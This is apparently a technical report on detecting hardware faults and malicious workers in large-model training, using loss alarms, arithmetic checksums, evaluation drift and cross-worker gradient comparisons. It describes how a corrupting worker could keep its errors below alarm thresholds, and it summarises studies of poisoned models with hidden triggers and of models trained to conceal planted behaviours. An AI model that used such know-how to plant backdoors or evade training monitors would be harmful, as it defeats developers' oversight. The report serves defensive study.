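| | 1B, sparse | 1B, dense | 0.6B, sparse | 0.6B, dense |
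|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.0172 | Diverged | 0.0230 | Diverged |
| Loss-spike alarm | 0.0172 | 0.115 | 0.0217 | 0.125 |
| Alarm on infinite or undefined values | 0.0172 | 0.118 | 0.0230 | 0.127 |
| Update-size detector | 0.0108 | 0.0054 | 0.0139 | 0.0038 |
| Protection by Xia and colleagues | Under 0.0001 | 0.0006 | Under 0.0001 | 0.0006 |

The loss-spike alarm did almost nothing against sparse faults. It stopped dense faults from making the run diverge, but the final loss was still more than 0.1 too high. The update-size detector, from Altenbernd and colleagues, handled dense faults well and removed just under 40% of the damage from sparse ones. It slowed training by 11% to 12% here, compared with about 1% in their own test.

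The best results came from the researchers' own method, which computes queries and keys twice, compares workers with one another, and rescales gradients so that bit flips do less damage. They ran the competing methods themselves, on small models early in training, so the differences might be smaller in other settings. The finding that the loss-spike alarm fails on sparse faults is easier to believe, because it held on both models and the other studies also found faults that did not show up in the loss.

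### How many faults the alarms catch

Zheng and colleagues tested the usual alarms on GPUs that ByteDance had confirmed as defective. An alarm on the loss or gradient norm caught 25% of them. Among faults the researchers injected, a loss alarm caught 16% after an average of 127 steps, and a gradient-norm alarm caught 17% after an average of 109. Saving and comparing every intermediate value caught all the injected faults immediately, but made training more than ten times slower. The researchers give no thresholds or false-alarm rates for the loss and gradient-norm alarms. Tighter thresholds might have caught more faults but interrupted training more often.

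Their other measurements help explain why coverage was so low. When they altered a tenth of the values by 1% or 10%, the loss initially changed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. On a faulty GPU, wrong intermediate values appeared well before the loss changed. Moving a run from 64 to 128 GPUs, a legitimate change, altered the loss more than a defective GPU did, because the software chose different ways to divide and combine the calculations.

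Repeating a run can help separate hardware faults from ordinary spikes. ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from one checkpoint, and six spiked, several at completely different steps. By contrast, when the K2 Team tried to reproduce an ordinary spike, it came back at almost the same step in most attempts. A spike that moves or disappears suggests faulty hardware, although a malicious worker could produce either pattern.

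### Checking the arithmetic directly

AEGIS, the system that found ByteDance's 18 incidents, checks calculations on each GPU during training rather than relying on the loss. Its sensor runs lightweight checks on selected calculations and saves a little evidence from each suspicious one. Its verifier uses that evidence to establish whether the result was wrong.

One of the sensor's checks uses an identity from matrix multiplication. Let $C = AB$, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a column of ones, so that multiplying by it adds up each row. Then

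$$C\mathbf{1} = (AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1})$$

The right-hand side takes far less computation than repeating the full multiplication, and the two sides should match except for rounding. Rounding is a serious obstacle because training commonly uses a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. A checksum method of this kind did not detect faults reliably in tests by Ma and colleagues. Lei and colleagues take the row sums from the 32-bit values that the chip holds before rounding to 16 bits, so there is much less rounding error to hide a fault.

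The sensor flags a multiplication when the two sides differ by more than a threshold. The software doubles the threshold after a flag and gradually lowers it if no more flags follow. For a typical multiplication, the sensor saves only the row of $A$ with the largest discrepancy and the matching row of $C$. The verifier then repeats the calculation for that row and compares the answers bit for bit.

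Attention has its own checksum. Each row of its weight matrix $P$ adds up to 1. If $D_O$ is the gradient arriving at attention's output and $D_V$ is the gradient passed back to the values, then $D_V = P^\top D_O$, and

$$\mathbf{1}^\top D_V = \mathbf{1}^\top P^\top D_O = (P\mathbf{1})^\top D_O = \mathbf{1}^\top D_O$$

The column sums of the two gradients must therefore agree. An error in the earlier calculation of $P$ can also break this equality, so one comparison that takes little compute can catch errors in several operations.

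The other kind of check uses work that the GPU already does twice. To save memory, training software discards many intermediate results from the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass. The sensor takes a short fingerprint of each version, and the verifier compares the two. Healthy hardware produces identical bits, so any mismatch confirms a fault. An error early in a chain of operations also changes the final result, so the sensor only needs to fingerprint the end of the chain.

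The verifier runs while a GPU is idle, for instance while it waits for data from another stage of the model. It finishes any remaining checks in a short period reserved at the end of each step. The whole system slowed ByteDance's training by 0.86%, with some of the checks running only on a sample of operations.

The 18 incidents came from 13 faulty GPUs. The comparison of recomputed results found 12 of the incidents, and the checksums and a related comparison between workers found the other six. Three incidents (17%) appeared as training failures such as an undefined loss, close to the 16% and 17% that Zheng and colleagues measured for injected faults. But both studies come from ByteDance, and 18 incidents is a small sample. If the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the visible share would run from about 4% to 41%. Engineers could also restart training as soon as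 AEGIS reported a fault, so some of the other 15 incidents might have become visible if training had continued.

A large enough fault on one machine can affect the global signals despite averaging. Lei and colleagues describe a run on about 10,000 GPUs in which a single incident produced clear spikes in loss and gradient norm. The spikes disappeared after engineers removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

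AEGIS also missed at least one fault, in a GPU that made its errors in a part of the model that the sensor did not cover. ByteDance's engineers found it when they checked for missed faults by repeating jobs and investigating crashes. In a separate test, AEGIS detected faults on all eight machines tested, while the vendor's diagnostic program detected them on only two. All eight had passed the checks before deployment and then shown corruption in ByteDance's cluster, so the comparison is biased against the vendor's program.

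The main difficulty in using these checks against a malicious worker is that they run on the suspect GPU. They can show that the GPU correctly carried out the calculations it was given, but a worker under an adversary's control can pass every check and then send a different gradient. AEGIS would help only if the corruption happened inside the calculations it checks and the adversary had not tampered with the monitoring software.

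### From faulty chips to a malicious worker

Random faults are a weak test of deliberate corruption, because an adversary can choose the errors, send them at every step and keep them below a known threshold. Even though Xia and colleagues picked the bits at random, faults in queries and keys did the most lasting damage while hardly moving the loss. An alarm threshold on the loss therefore doesn't limit how much harm can go undetected.

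Most of the faulty nodes in the study by Ma and colleagues did little measurable harm, although each one supplied the entire gradient. In the illustrative run with 1,024 replicas, a single replica would have to add an error about 2.4 times as long as its own noise to shift the average by the same 5.1%. That would raise the global gradient norm by about 0.1% if the error were perpendicular to the average and by about 5% if it were aligned. An alarm would miss the error in either case, but if it resembled these hardware errors, the trained model would probably be about the same.

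The low coverage figures therefore make the alarms' misses look more dangerous than they are, because they include defective GPUs and corrupted calculations, many of which made no difference to the finished model. An operator who wants a good model has little reason to interrupt training for faults that don't affect it.

The hardware evidence can't show whether someone could find errors that are just as small but much more harmful. None of these studies tested for a narrow change in the model's behaviour, so their results are somewhat reassuring about general degradation but offer almost no reassurance about a targeted change.

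Faulty chips, like malicious workers, can keep causing problems. Every incident that AEGIS detected was reproducible on the same GPU, although the time between errors ranged from seconds to days. A defender therefore has more than one chance to identify the machine.

### A drill with planted deviations

A team can test the alarms directly by corrupting a pilot run on purpose. The pilot uses the same model design, data and monitoring as the real run. The team alters the gradient from one randomly chosen worker at random times, then discards the resulting model. The people on call should not know the schedule, because part of their response is judging whether a spike looks harmless.

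The deviations need a common scale. Lei and colleagues set one for their checksums by measuring normal rounding error over 500 fault-free steps, then injected errors at fixed multiples of it, 100 times per setting. At the reference size, the 32-bit checksum detected 98% of the errors and the 16-bit version detected none. The 16-bit version needed errors 1,000 times the reference size to detect 84% of them, and 10,000 times to detect them all. Testing only one large error size would have made the two versions look equally good.

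For gradients, the team can measure planted deviations against the typical distance between one replica's gradient and the average. It can plant deviations at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 times that distance, both in random directions and along the average gradient, since direction changes the effect on the norm. Some should last one step and others many, because defective GPUs differ in how often they err. Some of ByteDance's produced a wrong result in every repeat of the same workload, and others in about one repeat in 100 million.

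A small pilot makes the global alarms look better than they are, because averaging over fewer replicas dilutes the error less. The error shrinks relative to the noise as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a pilot with 64 replicas that stands in for a run with 1,024 should use deviations a quarter as large. This correction is approximate, and it doesn't apply to per-worker statistics computed before averaging.

For each planted deviation, the team records whether an alarm went off within a fixed number of steps, and how long it took from the first corrupted update until somebody acted. The team also repeats the same stretch without the deviation to see how often an alarm would have gone off anyway, because an operator could otherwise credit the alarm with detections that were coincidences. If spikes came at random at the K2 Team's rate of about one every 2,500 steps, a 100-step window would contain one about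 4% of the time, and a 1,000-step window about a third of the time.

The team should record a miss as a latency longer than the window, because an average over only the successful detections understates latency. The 109-step average for the gradient-norm alarm, for instance, excludes the 83% of faults that the alarm never caught. A median over all trials includes the misses, and if the alarm missed more than half of the deviations, the median is longer than the window.

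Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty, which is easy to calculate. If the alarm misses a fraction $p$ of deviations, the chance of no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$.

| Trials, all detected | Exact upper limit on the miss rate | $3/n$ |
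|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

AEGIS detected eight out of eight, which by the exact formula is compatible with a miss rate of up to 31% on machines like those. The cross-worker check by Xia and colleagues raised no false alarms in 200 fault-free steps, which by the same formula is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.5% per step.

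The limit applies only to deviations like the ones the team planted, and only if the trials are independent. Ten deviations planted in the same worker within a few hundred steps give much less information than ten separate trials, because the optimizer's running averages carry one deviation's effects into the next. Pooling different sizes is also misleading. If a team runs 20 trials at each of five sizes and detects all 100 deviations, the miss rate for any one size could still be about 14%. The pooled limit of 3% applies to an attacker who picks among the five sizes at random, but a real attacker could use the size the alarms handle worst, or a kind of deviation the team never planted.

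## Watching validation loss and evaluation scores for drift

Alarms on the loss and gradient norm check each update as it happens. Periodic evaluation scores the resulting weights on held-out text. No training worker supplies that text, so a corrupted gradient can affect the score only by changing the model. Evaluation can therefore reveal damage long after the step that caused it, even if no alarm went off at the time.

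If the training workers pause and compute the validation loss together, a malicious worker can falsify its share. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), a report on a multilingual European model, describes scoring saved checkpoints on a separate group of machines to avoid slowing the training. This also keeps a malicious training worker from computing any part of the score.

### What large runs evaluate, and how often

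*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Its developers logged validation loss continuously but ran their five benchmarks only every 50 billion tokens, or 24 times in total. Corruption that began just after one benchmark run could affect about 4% of training before the next. Validation loss fell quickly in the first half of training and then fluctuated around a stable value.

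Teams usually keep the test material fixed so that scores stay comparable. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that accuracy on a fixed part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, rose during training from the 25% expected from guessing to about 55%. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a broader fixed suite covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding, along with the scores the model gives to selected key tokens.

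The Allen Institute for AI built a suite of 43 tasks for *Olmo 3* (2025). To find benchmarks that were too noisy, its researchers scored the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier 13-billion-parameter model and ten outside models trained with similar compute. They replaced 1,000-question samples with full question sets where they could. They also dropped some benchmarks, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which models kept switching between the two answers. These changes reduce false alarms, but the suite would no longer detect damage limited to a skill that only a dropped benchmark tested.

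A falling score is hard to interpret. The Bielik developers found that a decline usually pointed to a problem in the training data and was seldom reversible. But *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) found declines in ordinary runs. It compared ten random seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At every size except the largest, accuracy dropped somewhere between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An operator who saw this would probably suspect the data or the model's design long before suspecting a worker.

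### How small a change the validation loss can show

The validation loss is an average over $N$ tokens. If the losses of individual tokens have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the average has a standard error of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N} = \frac{3}{\sqrt{10{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.001$$

for 10 million tokens and a spread of 3. This treats the tokens as independent. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real error is somewhat larger.

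If corruption raises the loss by 10 on one token in ten million, the average loss rises by $10/10{,}000{,}000 = 0.000001$, roughly a thousandth of the standard error. A validation set of ten million tokens would contain about one such token on average, and about 37% of randomly drawn sets would contain none.

Scoring the same tokens on consecutive checkpoints makes the comparison sharper, because a token that is hard for one checkpoint is usually hard for the next. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a token's losses at the two checkpoints, the standard error of the difference is

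$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{N}}$$

With fresh text each time, $\rho$ is zero and the error is about 0.0013. With the same text each time, and assuming a correlation of 0.99, the error is about 0.00013, which is still 130 times the effect of the altered token. To measure the effect at three standard errors, the operator would have to score about 1.6 trillion tokens at each checkpoint, more than the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on in its entire training run.

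Even a precise measurement of a difference isn't enough to identify its cause, because the model is also learning. Late in the largest K2-Horizon run, a loss increase of 0.000001 would cancel about six steps of progress.

The operator can instead list the tokens whose loss rose most between two checkpoints. A rise of 10 would stand out far more in this list than in the average, provided the token is in the validation set. But ordinary training also makes the loss on individual tokens jump. If this happened by chance to one token in a million, the list would contain ten harmless entries for every harmful one.

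Random movement of the weights adds more noise. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), on the trillion-parameter Ling 2.0, distinguishes this from measurement noise. To reduce the noise from weight movement, the developers averaged the weights of several recent checkpoints and scored the averaged model. *MaP* (2025) proposes the same remedy and warns that swings between checkpoints can conceal problems in training. Marin, an open model-training project, instead adjusted the learning rate when training its 8-billion-parameter model. For the first 200,000 steps, its developers lowered the rate for 1,000 of every 10,000 steps, which let them see how well the model was performing.

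Averaging checkpoints makes recent sabotage harder to detect. In an average of five checkpoints, a change introduced since the previous save has only about a fifth of its full weight, so it is safer to score the latest checkpoint as well as the average.

### Why no clean reference exists

For most runs, an operator can learn little by training a second copy on trusted machines and measuring how far apart the weights are, as the weight drift on defective nodes showed. Two honest runs of the same recipe end up with different weights. Donaghy and colleagues explain that computers round after each addition, so the order in which a chip adds a long list of numbers changes the last digits of the sum. Their own model is an exception because their software fixes the order of every operation, so anyone can recompute a step and check it bit for bit.

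The loss also varies between honest runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measures this variation for a 300-million-parameter model by training five copies with different starting weights and data order. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082. Changing only the starting weights gave 0.0076, and changing only the data order gave 0.0072, so either source alone produced nearly as much variation as both together.

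This spread gives a band within which another honest run should fall. If $k$ honest runs have an average loss $\bar L$ and a standard deviation $s$, a 95% band for one more run is

$$\bar L \pm t_{k-1}\, s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}$$

Here $t_{k-1}$ accounts for estimating the spread from only a few runs. For five runs it is about 2.78, so the band extends about 0.025 on each side of the average. A corrupted run could finish 0.02 worse than the average and still look normal.

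The band may be much narrower in other setups. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), two seeds agreed to within 0.003, and the fault-free runs by Xia and colleagues varied by less than 0.0005. Nobody trains five copies of a frontier model just to measure the band, so developers would have to estimate it from smaller runs.

Individual answers vary more between seeds than total scores do. Van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how consistently models trained with different seeds chose the same answers. Kappa settled at about 0.5. On a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, that means two uncorrupted models give different answers to more than a third of the questions, even when their accuracy is the same. Only two of the 50 runs had clearly unusual accuracy, and both had also had loss spikes.

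A small number of runs can give the wrong sign for an effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a warm-up on artificial data helps a 3-billion-parameter model. On one measure, the warm-up improved the loss by 0.033 on average but worsened it by 0.014 in one of three seeds. The researchers note that the effect was about the size of the variation between checkpoints. For fine-tuned models, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of 3.4 percentage points on a 1,000-question benchmark and about twice as much variation between training runs. An operator who relied on the sampling error alone would raise too many alarms.

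The run's own earlier checkpoints are the most practical source for a band of expected scores. The operator fits a trend to past scores, measures the usual scatter around it, and investigates any score that falls outside the band. This works for corruption that starts partway through the run, but if a worker has sent wrong values from the first step, the trend already includes their effect.

### Three ways to narrow the search

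Scoring each kind of text separately shows damage that an overall average dilutes. In the looped-transformer study, the researchers held out a million tokens from each of three sources and reported each loss as well as a weighted mean. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (2023) introduces Paloma, which divides its text into 546 domains. Splitting 10 million tokens evenly among that many domains would leave about 18,000 in each. The table assumes that the operator scores the same tokens on both checkpoints and that the correlation is 0.99, as above.

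| | Overall average | Average for the affected domain |
|---|---|---|
| One token's loss rises by 10 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |
| Every token in one domain rises by 0.02 | 0.00004 | 0.02 |
| Standard error of the comparison | 0.00013 | 0.003 |

The domain-wide change is invisible in the overall average but more than six standard errors in its own domain. The single token stays hidden in both. With 546 domains to check, flagging every change beyond the usual 95% limits would produce about 27 false alarms at each evaluation. Raising the threshold to about four standard errors would nearly eliminate them, and the domain-wide change would still exceed it.

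Fixed probe sets can test a specific behaviour that would be rare in ordinary text. A team worried about insecure code could write several hundred coding requests, run them on every checkpoint and count the unsafe answers. Because every request tests the behaviour, a change too small to notice in the validation loss could be obvious in the count. The team has to think of the behaviour beforehand, and it should keep some probes secret from anyone who controls training machines. The Olmo developers kept four benchmarks out of their development work for a related reason, to avoid tuning the model to its tests.

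Predictions from smaller runs provide a reference that doesn't depend on the main run's history. Loss falls fairly predictably as models and datasets grow, so developers can train several small models, fit a curve and extrapolate. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that Marin's developers published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a 129-billion-parameter model, which reportedly achieved a lower loss. Comparing the actual loss with the prediction could reveal a general drop in quality even if the corruption began at the first step, but it would not reveal a narrow change. The prediction also has some error, and a corrupted run could still beat it.

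### Normal benchmark scores in a poisoned model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) shows how little ordinary scores can reveal. The study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, examined poisoned data, not corrupted gradients. The training machines calculated correctly, but some of the text was malicious and taught the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. In models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, 250 malicious documents were enough to create the backdoor. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

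The researchers measured how a backdoor affected ordinary performance in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained it on five poisoned batches near the end of its run, followed by 995 clean steps. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model's accuracy differed from the clean model's by at most one percentage point. When the researchers rescored the clean model, its score on one benchmark differed from the published figure by 1.5 points. An alarm threshold wide enough to allow for that discrepancy would also have missed the poisoned model.

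Probe prompts would have helped only if they closely resembled the trigger, because the poisoned model never switched language on text without a trigger. Just after poisoning, a similar but wrong phrase sometimes set off the switch, but this became rare again with further clean training. Frequent probing during training therefore has a somewhat better chance of catching the poisoning than a single test at the end.

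Souly and colleagues did not test whether one worker could create such a backdoor by altering gradients. Those alterations would have to survive averaging with honest gradients, which the poisoned batches did not have to do. Their result still applies to what benchmarks can detect, because a benchmark scores only the finished weights, regardless of what changed them.

### Auditing a model for hidden behaviour

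Auditors search a model for unwanted behaviour without knowing in advance what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

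An AI agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised that to 58.0%. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Models in the hardest group had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger training against confessing.

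Conditional behaviours were difficult to find by chance. The agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers through chat. When a tool had the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The suspect model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent something to follow up.

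These success rates are not detection rates for an alarm, because the agent was told to identify a planted behaviour and the test didn't measure how often it would accuse a clean model. The researchers also warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than behaviour that emerges more diffusely, which would make their models easier to audit. On the other hand, some planted behaviours may have been weak. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the benchmark's smaller 14-billion-parameter models with criteria fixed in advance, and only seven showed their behaviour clearly. Its method then worked on all seven, but by the formula for trials without a miss, the miss rate could still be as high as 35%.

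Searching for a backdoor's trigger has worked more often on simpler cases. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner lets a model generate text freely in the hope that it will repeat a memorised trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The same formula gives an upper limit of about 21% on its false-alarm rate. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests free generation on a backdoor triggered by a user's obsession with a fictional franchise rather than by a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples was related to the trigger, and even that one would not have activated the backdoor.

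Other detectors examine the weights directly, but these again need a clean reference. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with clean fine-tuned models. It flagged every backdoor that the researchers tested, but also two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test. The original false-alarm rate had looked better because all the clean models used to estimate it came from one training recipe. Fine-tuning is cheap enough to produce more clean models under other recipes, but a developer pretraining one very large model has no clean models to compare it with.

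## Comparing workers with each other before their gradients are averaged

Every data-parallel replica starts a training step from the same weights, so the other replicas' gradients show what an uncorrupted gradient should look like at that step. This gives a developer training one very large model a reference, even though there is no clean model to compare it with. The comparison requires measuring each worker before the all-reduce.

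Finding the bad machine without such measurements is slow. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs that numerical errors and silent corruption interrupted 37 times. Engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven hosts, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. Developers often start by comparing a run's loss and gradient norm with another run's, but Zhou, Zhao and colleagues point out in *OpGuard* that these totals give little guidance on why the runs diverged.

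### Which workers can be compared

Workers can only be compared meaningfully if they hold the same weights. Training slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describe the usual ways to divide a model. Tensor parallelism splits each layer between several GPUs, which Argonne advises keeping on one node because they have to combine their results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism splits the stack of layers into stages on different nodes. A worker's peers are therefore the workers that hold the same slice of the same stage in other replicas. If 10,240 workers train a model with four stages and eight slices per stage, each replica takes 32 workers, so there are 320 replicas and each worker has 319 peers.

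Some memory-saving schemes still allow this comparison. In fully sharded data parallelism, for example, each worker stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them, but all the workers compute gradients for the same weights.

An error can also spread within a replica before the step ends. Tensor-parallel partners combine results at every layer, so if one produces an error, all of them look unusual. When they share a node, the comparison still identifies the right one. Pipeline stages run on different nodes, so a healthy node can look faulty because an earlier stage sent it bad input.

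Even honest workers have different losses and gradients, because each one processes different text. For example, one may draw a batch of source code and another a batch of legal documents. In models that route each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, an expert's gradient also depends on how many tokens reached it. Mixing the sources evenly and giving each worker more text per step both narrow these differences.

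Giving several workers the same data removes the noise from comparisons between them. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) describes a scheme in which several workers process each piece of the batch and a central server compares their results. With seven workers and three copies of each piece, the scheme uses 35 pieces, one for every possible group of three workers, so any two workers share five pieces. If the operator expects at most $q$ malicious workers, the server can safely flag any worker that disagrees with at least $q+1$ others, because at most $q$ malicious workers can contradict an honest one. The duplication in this example triples the computation. Per-worker statistics avoid the repeated work but leave some noise in the comparison.

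### Four statistics to choose from

The illustrative run from earlier, with 1,024 replicas, a true gradient of length 1 and noise of length 30 on each replica, shows how much more a measurement before averaging can reveal. An honest replica's gradient has a length of about 30. Its direction agrees only slightly with everyone else's, since most of it is noise. The usual measure of agreement is the cosine of the angle between replica $i$'s gradient and the mean of the others:

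$$c_i = \frac{\langle g_i, \bar g_{-i}\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert \bar g_{-i}\rVert}, \qquad \bar g_{-i} = \frac{n\bar g - g_i}{n-1}$$

A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means a right angle, and −1 means the opposite direction. The second formula removes the replica's own share from the average. Leaving it in would badly distort the result in this example, because nearly half of the apparent agreement would come from comparing the replica with itself.

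| What one replica sends | Norm of the average | Norm of its own gradient | Cosine with the others' mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest gradient | 1.37 | 30 | 0.024 |
| Plus a random error as long as its noise | Up 0.02% | Up 41% | 0.017 |
| Plus an error of that length along the average | Up 2% | Up 43% | 0.72 |
| Its gradient with the sign reversed | Down 0.1% | Unchanged | −0.024 |

An error that barely changes the global norm raises the replica's own norm by 41%. How alarming that is depends on how much honest norms vary. If they typically differ by 10% because the replicas process different text, a 41% rise stands out. A random error a third as long would raise the norm by about 5%, which is within the normal variation.

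Reversing the sign leaves the norm unchanged, so only the cosine can reveal it, and the change from 0.024 to −0.024 is small. Real gradient noise is concentrated in far fewer directions than there are weights. If it behaved as though there were only 1,000 directions, honest workers' cosines would vary by about 0.03, and a single step could not reveal the reversal. If the noise were instead spread evenly over a billion weights, those cosines would vary by only about 0.00003, and the reversal would be obvious.

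Training software already computes two other statistics that could be compared across workers, the loss on each worker's own text and the size of its activations. Activations are the intermediate values that a network passes from layer to layer.

| Statistic | Extra cost | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | One pass over the gradient before the all-reduce | Errors about as long as the worker's noise, or longer | Reversed or rotated gradients of normal length |
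| Cosine with the others' mean | A saved copy of the gradient, or a compressed one, and a second pass | Reversed gradients and errors along the average | Small errors at right angles to the average |
| Activation size | Very little where a normalisation layer already computes it | Large errors in the forward pass, and the layer where they appear | Wrong values of normal size, and anything done to the gradient afterwards |
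| Loss on the worker's own text | None | Gross forward errors and broken input data | Every error in the backward pass, which starts after the loss is known |

The loss adds no overhead but is the weakest of the four measurements. The gradient measurements are the most relevant because they describe what enters the average. The saved copy takes up accelerator memory, which is usually full.

### A cross-worker check on activation size

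Xia and colleagues built a check on activation size, which they call the residual gain guard, and tested it on six GPUs that each held a complete replica. A transformer layer adds its results to a running signal in two places, once after attention and once after a simpler block called the multilayer perceptron. The check measures how much the signal grows at each addition. The size of a signal $x$ with $|x|$ entries is its root mean square:

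$$R(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} x_i^2}$$

For worker $r$, the gain is the change in the logarithm of that size:

$$g_r = \log\big(R(x_r^{\text{out}})+\epsilon\big) - \log\big(R(x_r^{\text{in}})+\epsilon\big)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents a logarithm of zero. Taking a ratio already cancels some differences between texts, because a batch that produces a large signal going in usually produces a large one coming out. The check then subtracts the median gain of the other workers at the same layer and step:

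$$e_r = g_r - \operatorname*{median}_{j\neq r}\, g_j$$

Leaving out worker $r$ prevents it from shifting its own reference. Finally, the check compares this deviation with a sliding window of recent deviations, $\mathcal H$, whose median is $\mu$:

$$z_r = \frac{|e_r-\mu|}{s}, \qquad s = \max\!\Big(1.4826\operatorname*{median}_{h\in\mathcal H}|h-\mu|,\; s_{\min}\Big)$$

This is the robust z-score that the K2 Team used on its loss curves, applied here to differences between workers. The floor $s_{\min}$ keeps trivial differences from getting huge scores when a window has very little variation.

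As a made-up example, suppose five workers have gains of 0.047, 0.048, 0.049, 0.050 and 0.051, meaning the signal grew by about 5%. A sixth has a gain of 0.062, or growth of about 6.4%. The median of the other five is 0.049, so the sixth worker's deviation is 0.013. If recent deviations centre on zero with a spread of 0.002, its score is 6.5.

The window covers 64 steps. At each step the software drops the largest of the six deviations and stores the other five, so a single worker that keeps deviating never widens the range that counts as normal. To set the thresholds, the researchers recorded the largest score at each monitored point during 100 fault-free steps and multiplied it by 2.5, which gave thresholds between about 10 and 25. The threshold rises further if the recent window contains larger scores. The top score also has to exceed the second-highest by at least half, which screens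 out steps where several workers are unusual at once.

That last rule suits accidental faults, which rarely affect two GPUs at once. But if two workers on a compromised node deviate equally, the rule suppresses the alarm. An operator worried about this should compare nodes with each other, or at least log the steps on which the rule suppressed an alarm.

The check adds little computation because the network's normalisation layers already compute most of what it needs, and it monitors only four layers. Together with the researchers' two other protections, it slowed training by 1.65% on the 1-billion-parameter model and 6.76% on the 0.6-billion one. In one calibration test on the larger model, it caught 41 of 48 faults that corrupted 100,000 values each, but only 17 of 48 that corrupted ten. On the smaller model, it caught 32 and 7 respectively.

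Those counts did not change when the researchers varied the multiplier from 1.5 to 3. The injected faults either far exceeded every threshold or stayed below the lowest one, so the test provides no evidence about errors in between. Random bit flips seldom produce moderate errors, but a malicious worker could.

### Checking the signals between pipeline stages

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis Research, 2026) describes a check for deliberate attackers in decentralised training, where strangers contribute computers over the internet. The model is split into pipeline stages, with several workers at each stage processing different text. Each worker sends activations forward to the next stage and later sends activation gradients back to the previous one. A trusted machine between the stages, called a verifier, receives and measures all this traffic.

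Training starts with a warm-up of 1,000 steps in which every worker is honest. During it, the verifier builds a running average $m_t$ of the activations $h_t^{(r)}$ from the $d$ workers at its stage:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{r=1}^{d} h_t^{(r)}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the average mostly reflects the last ten steps or so. A second running average, with $\beta = 0.8$, tracks the backward signals. After the warm-up, the verifier compares every signal with the running average in four ways:

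- The mean absolute difference averages the gap over all entries.
- The normalised Euclidean distance first rescales both signals to the same mean and spread, so it ignores overall size.
- The sign flip ratio is the fraction of entries whose sign differs from the average's.
- The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both signals onto random directions and measures how far apart the resulting distributions of values are.

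The verifier flags a signal when any of these distances $\Gamma$ is unusual by the standard of the last 100 steps:

$$|\Gamma - q_2| \ge k\,(q_3-q_1)$$

Here $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of recent honest distances. For activations, the multiplier $k$ starts at 1.5. On bell-shaped data, that puts the limit about two standard deviations from the median and would flag 4% of honest signals, so the software keeps adjusting $k$ to reach a chosen false-alarm rate. In the main experiment, the target for activations was 0.01%. The window holds only 800 values (eight workers for 100 steps), too few to measure a rate that low, so the limit probably stays near the largest recent honest value.

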